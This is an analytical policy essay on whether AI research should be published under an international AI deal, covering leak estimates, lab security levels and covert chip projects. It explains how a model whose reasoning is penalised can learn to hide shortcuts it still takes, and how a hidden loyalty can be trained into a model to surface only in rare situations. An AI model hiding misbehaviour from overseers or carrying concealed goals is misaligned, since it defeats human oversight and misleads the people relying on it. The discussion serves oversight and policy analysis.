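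Outsiders could not tell from the record why the loss had started to fall faster. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) criticised METR for leaving out what gw considers the default explanation, namely that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare compute. If that is right, the rapid fall may be a one-off. But if AI systems are now speeding up the research, the fall may continue or get faster, and regulators have much less time.

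The measurement may also explain part of the break. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact. Its author doubts this, but notes that the test set is small, as OpenAI admits, and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens along the way. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted on 5 December that the break doesn't appear in two broader indices of capability. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from writing longer outputs.

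To decide between these explanations, outsiders would need to know how much compute each training run used, when OpenAI found each improvement and how much of the work AI did. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, also asks companies to publish more data, because outsiders don't know how companies measure their algorithmic progress. A company's estimate depends on the size of the training run it uses, since some methods barely help small models but greatly help large ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, one method makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run with 100,000 times as much compute.

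OpenAI's loss figures were enough for people to find faults in the proposed rule, even though the figures contain no method that a covert project could copy. Explaining the acceleration would require more sensitive information, some of it about the algorithms.

### Better safety cases and more people to test them

Before allowing a risky system, a regulator might ask for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to train or use. Many safety cases will probably include the claim that overseers can read a model's reasoning and would notice a harmful plan. That claim can turn out to be false for reasons no one intended.

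Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts, and a programming mistake applies the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model can then avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts, even if it still takes them. Anyone who reads only the reasoning could believe that the model takes fewer shortcuts when it has only learned not to mention them.

A fall in a model's visible misbehaviour is weak evidence of safety unless the developer can show that training did not penalise the model's reasoning, because a penalty may have taught the model to hide its misbehaviour. If a company found that it had penalised the reasoning by accident and published the mistake, regulators would know to ask about it, and other companies could check their own code for the same fault. However, a single report would not show how common such accidents are or how many go unnoticed.

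Under total research transparency, outsiders could read the training code and the model's reasoning, and one of them might find the misdirected penalty before the developer did. The AI Futures Project cites this scrutiny as its main reason for publishing AI research. Under filtered transparency, a fairly small group inside the secured site would have to find every false assumption in every safety case.

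Publication would also let more people do safety research. Most people with the relevant skills work outside the frontier companies, at universities, nonprofits or companies that have fallen behind, and can't study the newest systems properly. The AI Futures Project says that giving them the same access as insiders would increase the labour going into alignment research. That seems right for reading code and criticising arguments, but experiments also need chips. If chips are the bottleneck, adding researchers will not increase the number of experiments proportionally, though the researchers may choose better ones.

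### Catching cheats, checking regulators and exposing hidden loyalties

Suppose the United States and China ban training methods that make reasoning unreadable, and a company wants to use one anyway. If only a few overworked auditors read its training logs, the company can study their habits and disguise the run accordingly. If the logs are public, it has to disguise the run from every analysis that anyone might try. This deters cheating, because published logs stay available and a tool invented years later might expose the run. However, it only works inside declared data centres, because a covert project's chips produce no public logs.

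Published research would also help people judge whether an official is abusing safety rules or a company is falsely accusing them of it. A court can order a company or an agency to hand over documents, but the judge will still need independent experts to explain them, and so will a legislature. If the research is already public, both a company challenging a ban and the official defending it can cite measurements that those experts can repeat.

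A hidden loyalty is a goal that a developer secretly trains into a model, such as favouring its owner or a political party. A government might order one in the name of national security. The model could pass ordinary tests if it followed the hidden goal only in rare situations, such as a constitutional crisis. If records of the training process were public, someone who suspected a hidden loyalty could search them for the instructions, examples or rewards that created it.

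Auditors could look for these too, but they may not want to find them. The AI Futures Project gives the example of American companies that share a political bias and train it into their models. American auditors might be too busy to notice, or might not mind because their government has the same bias. Chinese auditors might also be too busy, or might not care. The group believes that total research transparency "basically kills this threat" unless the two governments collude. That is too confident as long as much of the training data stays hidden from everyone. A few thousand carefully chosen examples in the hidden data might be enough to bias a model, and the public code that loads them would look normal.

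### Evidence without a way to decide

The AI Futures Project's critics accept some of these benefits but doubt they would lead to good decisions. One critic, who welcomes open and reproducible AI science, thinks Plan A has plenty of detail on how governments would see what everyone is doing but almost none on how they would settle disputes about it.

The scenario includes such a dispute over continual learning, where a model keeps learning after its release. Other countries learn of the practice through publication, and its fate then depends on whether most nations consider it unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". The critic sees this as the Chinese and American presidents yelling, bargaining and threatening. International agreements usually try to replace that with rules, such as the World Trade Organization's procedure for trade disputes. The stakes would also be unusually high, because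 Plan A leaves China and the United States each able to destroy the other's AI data centres if talks fail.

The critic compares this with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can detect missiles in the air. A dangerous step in AI might have no such signal, only a panel of experts known for disagreeing. OpenAI's loss record fits this worry, since different people read the same curve as a one-off recovery, a lasting acceleration or a possible measurement error. Toner and colleagues expect that new data may not settle the argument over automated AI research, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how research works.

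A Plan A co-author replied that the group had debated how much structure to prescribe and had deliberately kept it loose. The co-author thought publication would improve on the present situation even if nations had to improvise case by case, and said the group would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. The co-author thus concedes that publication doesn't supply the procedure. Governments could supply part of it by agreeing in advance which evidence will trigger which action, as Pachocki's common limits would. They would then argue about the threshold before they knew whose model would reach it, and publication would help them check whether a model had.

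In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the plan's authors argued that restrictions on sharing research would probably make the public worse at judging AI risks and safety cases. A commenter doubted that more evidence would change anyone's mind and saw little point in publishing it, arguing that people who still dismiss the danger have already ignored what is publicly known. The argument over OpenAI's proposal gives both of them some support. Outsiders quickly improved the discussion of a particular rule, but there is no sign that the record persuaded anyone who thought AI harmless.

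### Too many warnings for one agency

Publication can also bring an agency more warnings than it can assess in time. Suppose an Indian company publishes the code for a three-month training run, and a thousand people study it within a week. If each has a 2 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, the agency will receive about twenty mistaken warnings, and perhaps one or two correct ones. It has to read them all, hear the company's response and consult the Indian government, and by then the run may be over. A competitor that wanted to delay the company could send more warnings.

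Critics can do some of the sorting for the agency by answering each other, as gw did with METR's analysis. AI systems can help too, although the agency would have to trust their summaries. The surest remedy is to make the company wait until the agency has decided, which is easier under Plan A because it deliberately slows AI development. At the pace of late 2026, an agency that needed six months for a decision would often be judging a model its developer had already replaced.

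Keeping the research secret does not make the decision easier. The agency would receive fewer warnings, but its own staff would have to find all the flaws. Toner and colleagues point out that a legal list of required disclosures can become outdated and then make it harder to ask for what matters now. Publishing nearly everything avoids the need for a list but gives the agency far more to read.

### Research that companies would rather not do

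The transparency plan itself lists safety theatre as a drawback of full publication. A company that must publish every result may avoid experiments that could embarrass it, such as a serious search for bad behaviour in its own models, and instead run tests it expects to pass. Under filtered transparency, it would have to show bad results only to auditors and perhaps other companies, so it might search harder for bad behaviour.

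For example, someone has to notice that the misdirected penalty reached the model's reasoning, and then measure how many shortcuts the model is hiding. A developer has less to fear from this work if it can finish the analysis in private and then explain the mistake in its own words. It might be less willing to investigate if journalists were reading the logs from the first day.

Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring certain tests, and under the transparency plan outsiders could pay to run the tests that might embarrass a company. Neither would fully replace willing insiders, who know which parts of a system worry them. If most serious faults are found because a company's own staff look for them, this is a strong argument for giving staff some privacy while they look. There seems to be no good evidence on what share of serious faults are found this way.

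### Code without the model

Even complete published code may not be enough for an audit, because the behaviour that comes out of training often surprises the developers. A careful reader of the code could find a misplaced penalty, but somebody would have to examine what the model did to learn whether it had begun to hide its shortcuts, and how often.

Under the transparency plan, outsiders could test the model's behaviour on the research site. But a technique that needs the model's weights or activations would have to run there as software and return a short answer. The auditor would have to trust that the site ran the software on the right model and did not alter the result.

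## Can AI algorithms be kept secret?

Forbidding companies from publishing an algorithm doesn't by itself keep it secret. Spies may steal it, employees may take it to their next job, and competitors may work it out themselves. If a covert project would learn most frontier methods anyway, a government that forbids publication loses outside scrutiny and gains little protection.

Weights are easier to guard than algorithms because a company can decide where to keep the file. An earlier RAND study of weight security, cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, sets out five security levels, and from the second level upwards companies store weights only on servers, never on laptops. No company could apply that rule to an algorithm. Within a month of its discovery, a thief might be able to get the training method that cuts compute by two-thirds from any one of these sources: code in a shared repository,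 a design document, a slide for executives, settings in the logs of test runs, or one of the hundred people who know the idea.

How hard an algorithm is to protect depends on how complex it is, how many people need it for their work, where they record it, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. The training method is harder to protect because it is short, widely needed and written down in many places, but customers who use the model can't easily tell how the company trained it. Some secrets give an advantage for only weeks before somebody finds the same thing or something better, while others give one for years. Failed experiments can also be worth hiding, because rivals who know about them can avoid repeating them.

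### RAND's five levels of protection

Twenty experts contributed to the RAND study, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing. The team also interviewed eight experts individually. The experts judged which attacks were feasible for attackers of different strengths and how well various defences would work. Most were security specialists, and only one was an expert in AI research. The study is therefore better evidence on how secrets get out of organisations than on how much strict security would hinder researchers.

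The team catalogued 44 kinds of attack in nine categories. Four categories concern intrusion into computer systems: running unauthorised code, misusing logins, undermining access controls, and bypassing them. The other five are weaknesses specific to AI, human intelligence (spying through people), surveillance and interception, physical intrusion, and attacks through suppliers. Of the 44 kinds, 38 came from the earlier study of weights, and the team added six. Five of the new ones involve people revealing information, or someone watching or listening.

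The workshop participants worried most about human intelligence, meaning information gathered from people, including employees who unintentionally give something away at a conference. They also thought that even an amateur with $1,000 could carry out several of the attacks, because these rely on the defender's mistakes. The company's own AI tools are a newer concern, since a coding assistant with access to all the company's code might reveal one team's secrets to another.

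Brass-Gershovich and colleagues then set out five levels of protection, each meant to stop a stronger attacker. Each level includes the measures of the ones below it.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's rough resources | What the developer has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic measures such as stronger logins, encryption and intrusion detection |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; security training; exit procedures for leavers |
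| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or one employee with access | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, monitoring for unusual behaviour, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | Leading intelligence agencies, in standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, strict travel rules, duty to report relationships, review of staff publications |
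| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Research only at approved secure sites, government-style vetting, no remote work, living quarters on site |

The first two levels cost little, and many developers have probably reached them already. Level 3 noticeably slows work down but resembles what defence contractors do. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company operates, and it might need help from the state, which has experience vetting people and building secure sites. Some of the preparations take years. Even at level 5, by RAND's definition, the system only "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

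The experts disagreed about whether the top levels are worth the burden, though they largely agreed on the facts. Those who wanted strict measures mostly accepted that the burden was heavy, and those who stressed the burden mostly accepted that the measures were necessary for security. The team leaves the decision to each organisation, which might sensibly protect its weights at level 4 and its algorithms at level 2. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, had already rated the two separately for *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario. Total research transparency is an extreme version of this approach, with very strong protection for weights and almost none for algorithms.

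Strict secrecy could also weaken safety work inside the company. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the RAND team expects this to be especially hard in AI research, where people often have to combine ideas from several fields. The engineers who know the new training method might be in one compartment, while the people who study whether a model's reasoning is readable are in another. The company could then take much longer to notice that the method makes the reasoning unreadable.

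### Employees who leave and employees who steal

Researchers often move between frontier companies, as the figures on DeepMind's departures show. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are, doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law bars researchers from handing over documents or specific secrets but lets them use their general skill and experience, and specific secrets are hard to separate from general experience. A new colleague who says "I wouldn't bother with that approach" may save a company months of work without sharing any documents.

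Restricting a secret to a small group helps less than one might expect. Suppose only forty people know the training method, and each has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that at least one leaves that year is over 98 per cent (1 − 0.9^40). Many of those who leave will keep quiet, but a single person who talks can reveal the method.

Outright theft is harder to count. In one well-documented case, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material on Google's AI technology to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. While at Google, he secretly negotiated to become chief technology officer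 of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He was arrested in March 2024, almost two years after the copying began.

In August 2026 a judge overturned part of the conviction (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026), upholding the verdict on trade secrets but acquitting Ding of espionage (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, which was not enough to prove that he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. In October the US government nevertheless imposed sanctions on his company and four Chinese investment entities. Ding is appealing against the conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned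 over US AI trade-secret theft*).

If the theft really was feeble, that is a bad sign for security, because it worked for a long time against one of the world's most experienced technology companies. The stolen material can also be very small. At 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages come to about 6 megabytes, less than a millionth of a 10-terabyte weight file. But the case is weak evidence of how much foreign states steal. The prosecution could not prove that a state was behind it, and only thieves who get caught end up in court, and they are probably the clumsier ones. The prosecutors also did not have to show that the stolen pages had helped anybody build a better AI system.

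### Learning from a model's answers

A competitor can also learn from the product. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports that OpenAI has suggested DeepSeek built its R1 model this way, using OpenAI's o1. Researchers have even extracted parts of one OpenAI model just by querying it. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, told the magazine that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract sensitive information from it.

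Distillation copies what a model does but reveals little about how its developer trained it. A covert project that distilled the model trained with the more compute-efficient method might get a good model, but it would not learn how to cut its own compute by two-thirds. It would still need to do its own research to go beyond the model it had copied.

Publishing or hiding research makes little difference to distillation. All three regimes that allow new training runs also let the public use frontier models, so a covert project could query the models through ordinary-looking customer accounts under any of these regimes. Only withholding the models, or limiting what customers can do with them, would help much. The problem is unsolved, and the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists better ways to limit the gains from distillation as a topic for further study.

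### From o1 to R1 in four months

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. The model reasoned at length before it answered, which made it much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, but it withheld the details and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of roughly similar ability, and published its weights and a paper on how it had trained the model.

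There are several possible explanations, and more than one may be true. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea. It may also have got the idea from o1, since a team can search with more confidence when it knows an approach works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of reasoning models as an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. DeepSeek may also have trained on o1's answers, as OpenAI suggested, or someone may have passed it information. The four months alone don't show which of these mattered most.

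They also understate how long OpenAI had the method to itself, because the company must have developed it well before September. A developer that hid both the method and the product could have kept its lead longer, since everyone knows what to look for once the product is on sale.

DeepSeek was also far better equipped than many covert projects would be. It reported $5.6 million in training compute for V3, the model released shortly before R1, but that figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by the RAND team estimate that DeepSeek spent a total of well over $500 million on hardware. A rival with that much hardware can test many ideas until one works. A covert team with few chips would have to choose its experiments more carefully, so a published method might save it more time.

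The lag between the leaders and their followers has stayed short. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the strongest closed American ones. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. For each level, it fits a line over time through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. By this method, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, so it halves every two to three months, compared with about eight months in the older figures that RAND quotes. At the slower rate, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model in a year.

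A commenter on the analysis's LessWrong version objected that a few models largely drive the result, especially Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people believe that Meta and xAI used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Suppose a company uses ten times as much compute as necessary to reach a new capability level, and a year later an ordinary competitor reaches it with a thirtieth of that amount. Only a factor of three comes from progress, and the remaining factor of ten comes from the first company's waste. The commenter expected the method to give results similar to earlier estimates if such models were excluded. Even the higher figure wouldn't show how much leaks contribute, since followers also benefit from published papers, distillation, better data and their own discoveries.

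### Should governments lock down the laboratories?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for much stricter secrecy in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He warned that within 12 to 24 months American companies would leak to China the key breakthroughs behind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He considered protecting algorithms more urgent than protecting weights, because the weights worth stealing did not exist yet, but companies were already developing the methods that would produce them. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, that companies did hardly any background checks, and that some of these people talked about their work at parties.

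Aschenbrenner thought that companies could still protect their algorithms. Many employees may need to know the general idea of a breakthrough, but perhaps only dozens need the details, and a company could vet and closely monitor them. He noted that trading firms keep their secrets even though an hour's conversation could give away a firm's whole advantage. He believed AI companies could do the same against ordinary industrial espionage. If China made stealing AI its top priority, however, companies would need a government's help with vetting, secure buildings and the threat of prison for leakers.

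He also answered the objection that security slows research. A company that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown on its own may lose to its competitors, so none wants to go first. But if all accept it, the country keeps a lead that grows at 90 per cent of the old speed, which is better than a lead that a rival can steal at once. This answer is persuasive if the slowdown is only 10 per cent and the measures stop the leaks. RAND's description of levels 4 and 5 suggests a larger slowdown, and no amount of security stops a rival from making the same discovery independently.

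Others doubt that a laboratory could be that secure and still do good research. By one measure that AI Frontiers cites, nearly half of the top AI researchers come from China, and it might be impossible to complete background checks on many of them. A standard government check can take months or years. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, predicted that top engineers would rather join a start-up than live in rural North Dakota.

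Nevo replied that RAND's highest security level would not confine a whole company to a sealed facility, because most of the work doesn't require anyone to read the weights of the full frontier model. That is a good answer for weights but not for algorithms, because researchers can hardly improve an algorithm they aren't allowed to know. Nevo later co-wrote the RAND study of algorithms, which predicts that security will conflict more sharply with productivity for algorithms than for weights.

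Public evidence since 2024 doesn't show whether Aschenbrenner's warning came true. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) still described security at frontier laboratories as far below what they would need to withstand determined attacks by states, and called insiders a big problem. A year later, RAND thought that many developers might have the basic security measures in place, but that they would probably need help from the national security community to reach the top levels. The Ding case led to a conviction, but the copying had ended before Aschenbrenner wrote, and he had cited the arrest.

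The short Chinese lag doesn't show whether algorithms can be kept secret either. Aschenbrenner expected a few American laboratories to pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked. They have not, which could mean that the secrets leaked, but rediscovery and distillation would have the same effect. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom he quotes, assumed that China was already downloading all American AI research every night. If that assumption is right, publication would give China's government almost nothing new.

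### How much would leak without publication?

The AI Futures Project estimates the leak fraction, the share of algorithmic progress at the frontier that reaches outsiders, for each regime that allows new training runs.

| Regime | Leak fraction | Extra leakage under total research transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | about 67% | – |
| Filtered transparency | about 47% | 20 percentage points |
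| Algorithmic security | about 14% | 53 percentage points |

The estimate for total research transparency is well below 100 per cent because not all progress consists of ideas that somebody can read and copy. Improvements that lie in very large datasets, for example, would often stay in the opaque database. The fractions depend heavily on which kind of progress turns out to matter more. The group calls them very rough best guesses, says its members are not security experts, and would like experts to make their own forecasts. RAND's study can't replace the guesses because it rates how feasible each attack is, not how often attacks succeed.

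If the figures are roughly right, people overestimate the harm of publication when they blame it for everything a covert project could read, because some of that would reach outsiders anyway. Suppose frontier companies make 100 equally valuable improvements. About 67 would reach outsiders under total research transparency, 47 under filtered transparency, and 14 from a sealed site. Publication would therefore be responsible for 20 of the 67 compared with filtered transparency, and for 53 compared with a sealed site. Anyone who argues that publication is dangerous should therefore say which regime would replace it.

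The smaller difference depends heavily on the guess for filtered transparency. Publication would add 37 points, nearly twice as much, if 30 per cent leaked under that regime, but only 7 if 60 per cent did. None of the three figures describes the companies of late 2026, which lack both the guarded boundary and the auditors' reports of the filtered regime.

A single percentage also leaves out when an algorithm leaks, so the group would especially welcome forecasts that include timing. A method that a researcher remembers and takes elsewhere after eighteen months counts the same as one that anyone can download on the first day. Publication makes nearly everything available at once, so the 20 points probably understate how much it helps a covert project.

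Short, simple ideas are the most likely to leak under any disclosure policy, so the improvements that only publication would reveal may be the long and complicated ones, such as a complete training pipeline with all its settings. Publication also means that a covert project doesn't have to check whether a rumour is true or a stolen document is complete.

Leaks also reach fewer people than publication does. A spy takes an idea to one government, and an employee who changes jobs takes it to one competitor, while publication makes it available to everybody. Under filtered transparency, the United States and China might learn a good deal from their own auditors. A third country with chips but no auditors and a weaker intelligence service would gain more from publication than either of them.

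Sealing the site would keep the most information secret, but governments could not do it quickly. It requires much of what RAND puts at level 5, including special buildings and vetted staff, as well as researchers who agree to stay inside. Until these were in place, a government that decided against publication would have to rely on something closer to filtered transparency or on companies' existing security.

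## How much would leaked algorithms help a covert project?

Leaked algorithms let a covert project make do with fewer chips. Researchers express the benefit as effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms:

effective compute = chips × running time × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency is relative to a baseline, usually the methods of some earlier year. In the earlier example, a new training method cuts compute by two-thirds, so a team with 10,000 undeclared chips that learns it can do the work of 30,000 chips running the old method. If the team then learns another method that halves the remaining compute, its chips can do the work of 60,000, provided the two savings don't overlap.

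### How fast algorithms have improved

The historical halving time of eight months comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold, or 2.83-fold a year.

Later estimates vary widely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain for the same period from individual inventions and gets a factor of about 2.1 a year, or 3,360 in all. It also cites a criticism that the older total may be ten times too high, because models grew larger over time and the analysis may have credited algorithms with some of the gains from extra compute. MIRI's much higher estimate, a factor of 16 to 60 a year, may be inflated by a few wasteful models. Over five years, a yearly factor of 2.1 compounds to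 41, 2.83 to about 180, and 16 to about a million.

None of these figures measures progress in late 2026. The 2012–2023 figures leave out reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that these models were equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though they cost more to run. The figures also predate the sharp and still unexplained fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. The examples below use a round factor of three a year, close to the historical rate.

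The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger models that all use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each word. The series seems to become 63 per cent more efficient every year compared with the LSTM, a kind of network common before the transformer, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer throughout. A covert project would start from the methods of its own day, so a rate measured against the methods of 2012 may exaggerate what it stands to gain.

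### How many chips could a state hide?

The AI Futures Project has published several figures for the size of a covert project, and they differ by a factor of six. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029.

| Figure | H100-equivalents | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of the world's chips | 3 million | Chips the two governments could not trace |
| 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute | 200,000 to 2.8 million | What China could divert, starting a year before the deal, without giving the US unambiguous evidence (80 per cent interval) |
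| Median of the group's model | 1.5 million | Diverted chips, before allowing for later detection |
| Covert project in one branch of the story | 500,000 | The chips that project actually has |

The 1.5 per cent is best read as close to an upper limit, because it lies just above the top of the interval for a competent Chinese effort, and because some untraceable chips will be broken or in use at small companies that have nothing to hide. The median of 1.5 million is for a project on its first day. Larger projects are easier to find, so the ones that last would tend to be smaller, which may be why the branch uses 500,000. The group is unsure about all this. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they list the subject among those that most need further research.

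The size of the compute gap depends on whether the covert project is compared with the whole world or with a single laboratory. About half of the 200 million chips do AI research in the scenario, so a project with 500,000 chips would have a 200th of the world's research compute, and one with 1.5 million would have a 67th. One of the plan's authors estimated that the covert project would have about a 30th of the compute that a leading laboratory had before the deal, which implies a laboratory with 15 million chips if the project has 500,000. The 200-fold gap is the better guide to how much research the project could do compared with everyone else, and the 30-fold gap is the better guide to whether it could train a model like the best company's.

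Both gaps should widen after the deal. Declared data centres would keep receiving new chips, while the hidden ones would age and fail.

### How would anyone find the hidden chips?

AI chips are easier to trace than most contraband because few companies can make them. *Introducing Plan A* explains that a handful of firms, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design the chips, and a handful of factories in Taiwan, the United States and China produce them. Under the deal, both countries would put auditors in the factories to ensure that every new chip went to an inspected site. Existing chips are harder to trace, but most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of a podcast about Plan A, estimate that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. Investigators would search chip companies' sales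 records for the rest.

Intelligence agencies would have to find whatever the records missed. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 500,000 of them need about 700 megawatts, which is hard to hide from anyone who watches power lines and waste heat. By 2029, newer chips might do the same work with a quarter of the electricity. A state that split the project between a dozen sites would need only about 15 megawatts at each, no more than an ordinary factory uses. Spies might do better by watching people, because a project of this size needs hundreds of engineers, any of whom might defect or talk.

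Experience with tracing chips hasn't been encouraging so far. In *Covert Compute*, a report from the research nonprofit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) finds that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China after years of American export controls. The routes include purchases by universities and shipments through South-East Asia. Kondi also examines the owners of a $4.6 billion chip importer that US authorities were already investigating. At an assumed $30,000 per H100-equivalent, that sum would buy about 150,000 of them, nearly a third as many as the covert project has in the Plan A branch.

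Kondi's report also gives some reason for optimism, since it reconstructs these routes from Chinese government records, trade data and company registers, without inspectors. Plan A's auditors would see far more and have the formal cooperation of both governments. But a careful cheat would set chips aside before the deal, under today's weaker controls, and auditors could not observe those sales afterwards. American investigators would also depend on Chinese records for chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make.

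The longer a covert project runs, the more likely it is to be found. If investigators have a 10 per cent chance of finding it in any year, it has a 59 per cent chance of lasting five years and a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten. One of the plan's authors estimated that a covert project would have about a 10 per cent chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. The group expects that by then both governments will be very confident that no such project exists, but this depends on better tools that nobody has yet built, including reliable lie detectors. Leaked algorithms would also reduce the project's risk of discovery by letting it finish sooner.

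### Five years of leaks

The leak fractions in the transparency plan allow an estimate of what a covert project would gain, though one as rough as the fractions themselves. The example makes these assumptions:

- Algorithms at the frontier become three times as efficient every year, or 3^5 = 243 times in five years.
- The leak fraction applies to the logarithm of progress. If the 243 consists of 100 equally valuable improvements, each multiplies efficiency by about 1.056, and a project that learns 67 of them gains 1.056^67, or about 40.
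- The project has 500,000 H100-equivalents throughout. It learns each leaked improvement at once and discovers nothing itself.
- Whatever leaks works as well on the project's chips as it does at the frontier.

| Regime | Leak fraction | Gain in efficiency | Effective size after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 243^0.67 ≈ 40 | 20 million |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 243^0.47 ≈ 13 | 6.6 million |
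| Algorithmic security | 14% | 243^0.14 ≈ 2 | 1.1 million |

Full publication would give the project a 40-fold gain, but it starts with a 200-fold gap, so it would still have only a fifth of the effective compute that the world's declared research had when the deal began. That is more than a leading laboratory had at that time, which was 15 million chips. Under filtered transparency, the project would have less than half as much as that laboratory, and under algorithmic security about a fourteenth as much.

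Meanwhile the declared developers would have made the full 243-fold gain. Their lead over the project would grow from 200-fold to about 1,200-fold with publication, 3,700-fold with filtered transparency and 22,000-fold with a sealed site, before counting any new chips. Reading published research is therefore not enough for a covert project to overtake developers who keep advancing.

A covert project could still reach a dangerous level of capability in absolute terms. Under Plan A, the declared developers stop in the mid-2030s, when their AI is roughly at the level of top human geniuses, but a covert project would not stop with them. If the declared developers also stopped looking for new algorithms during the pause, fewer would reach the covert project.

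The next table shows how long the project would need to match the effective compute that others had on the day of the deal. At the slower rate, a factor of 1.41 a year, the necessary compute halves every two years.

| Annual progress at the frontier | Gap to close | Total research transparency | Filtered transparency | Algorithmic security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 30-fold | 5 years | 7 years | 22 years |
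| 3 times | 200-fold | 7 years | 10 years | 34 years |
| 1.41 times | 30-fold | 15 years | 21 years | 70 years |
| 1.41 times | 200-fold | 23 years | 33 years | 109 years |

Slowing the discovery of algorithms delays a covert project more than filtering them does. With a 30-fold gap, moving from full publication to filtered transparency adds two years at the fast rate, while keeping full publication and slowing progress to 1.41 a year adds ten. This supports the transparency plan's main answer to leaks, which is to have fewer new algorithms to leak. But if the governments failed to slow progress, publication would help the covert project at the fast rate.

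The table also helps answer one reader's question about the covert branch. The pause began about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, yet the hidden project reaches the level of top experts only in 2043. The reader wondered why one year's work should take more than ten. One author replied that compute drives progress and the project has very little. On the simple assumptions above, frontier algorithms would have to improve by a factor of about 1.8 a year for a project to need 13 years to close a 200-fold gap under full publication. That is slower than the historical rate, but not absurdly slow.

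Over five years, the extra 20 percentage points that leak under publication amount to one year of the frontier's progress (0.20 × 5 = 1), which makes the project three times as strong as it would be under filtered transparency. The group's two main figures for the project's size, 500,000 and 1.5 million chips, also differ by a factor of three, so an error of that size in counting chips would matter as much as the choice between publishing research and filtering it. If the governments failed to trace 5 per cent of chips instead of 1.5 per cent, the hidden stock could be slightly more than three times as large. Better tracing might therefore compensate for publication, but governments would want it under either regime.

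The example probably understates what the project could do in one respect, because real engineers would discover some things themselves. That would help most under algorithmic security, where the project learns little from anyone else. But the project would need time to implement each leaked method, and it would have trouble hiring openly. It would also be unable to use the best legal AI systems as research assistants, or at least have to disguise what it used them for, because Plan A monitors their use for AI research.

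### What a covert project can copy

Some advances spread less easily than a new architecture or optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training). The table shows what a covert project would need to use each kind of advance.

| Advance | What the covert project would need besides the idea |
|---|---|
| New architecture or optimiser | A few engineers and some test runs |
| Library of training environments | The environments themselves, and the machines to run them |
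| Software designed around one kind of chip | The same chips, connected in the same way |
| Method that works only at very large scale | Far more chips than it has |

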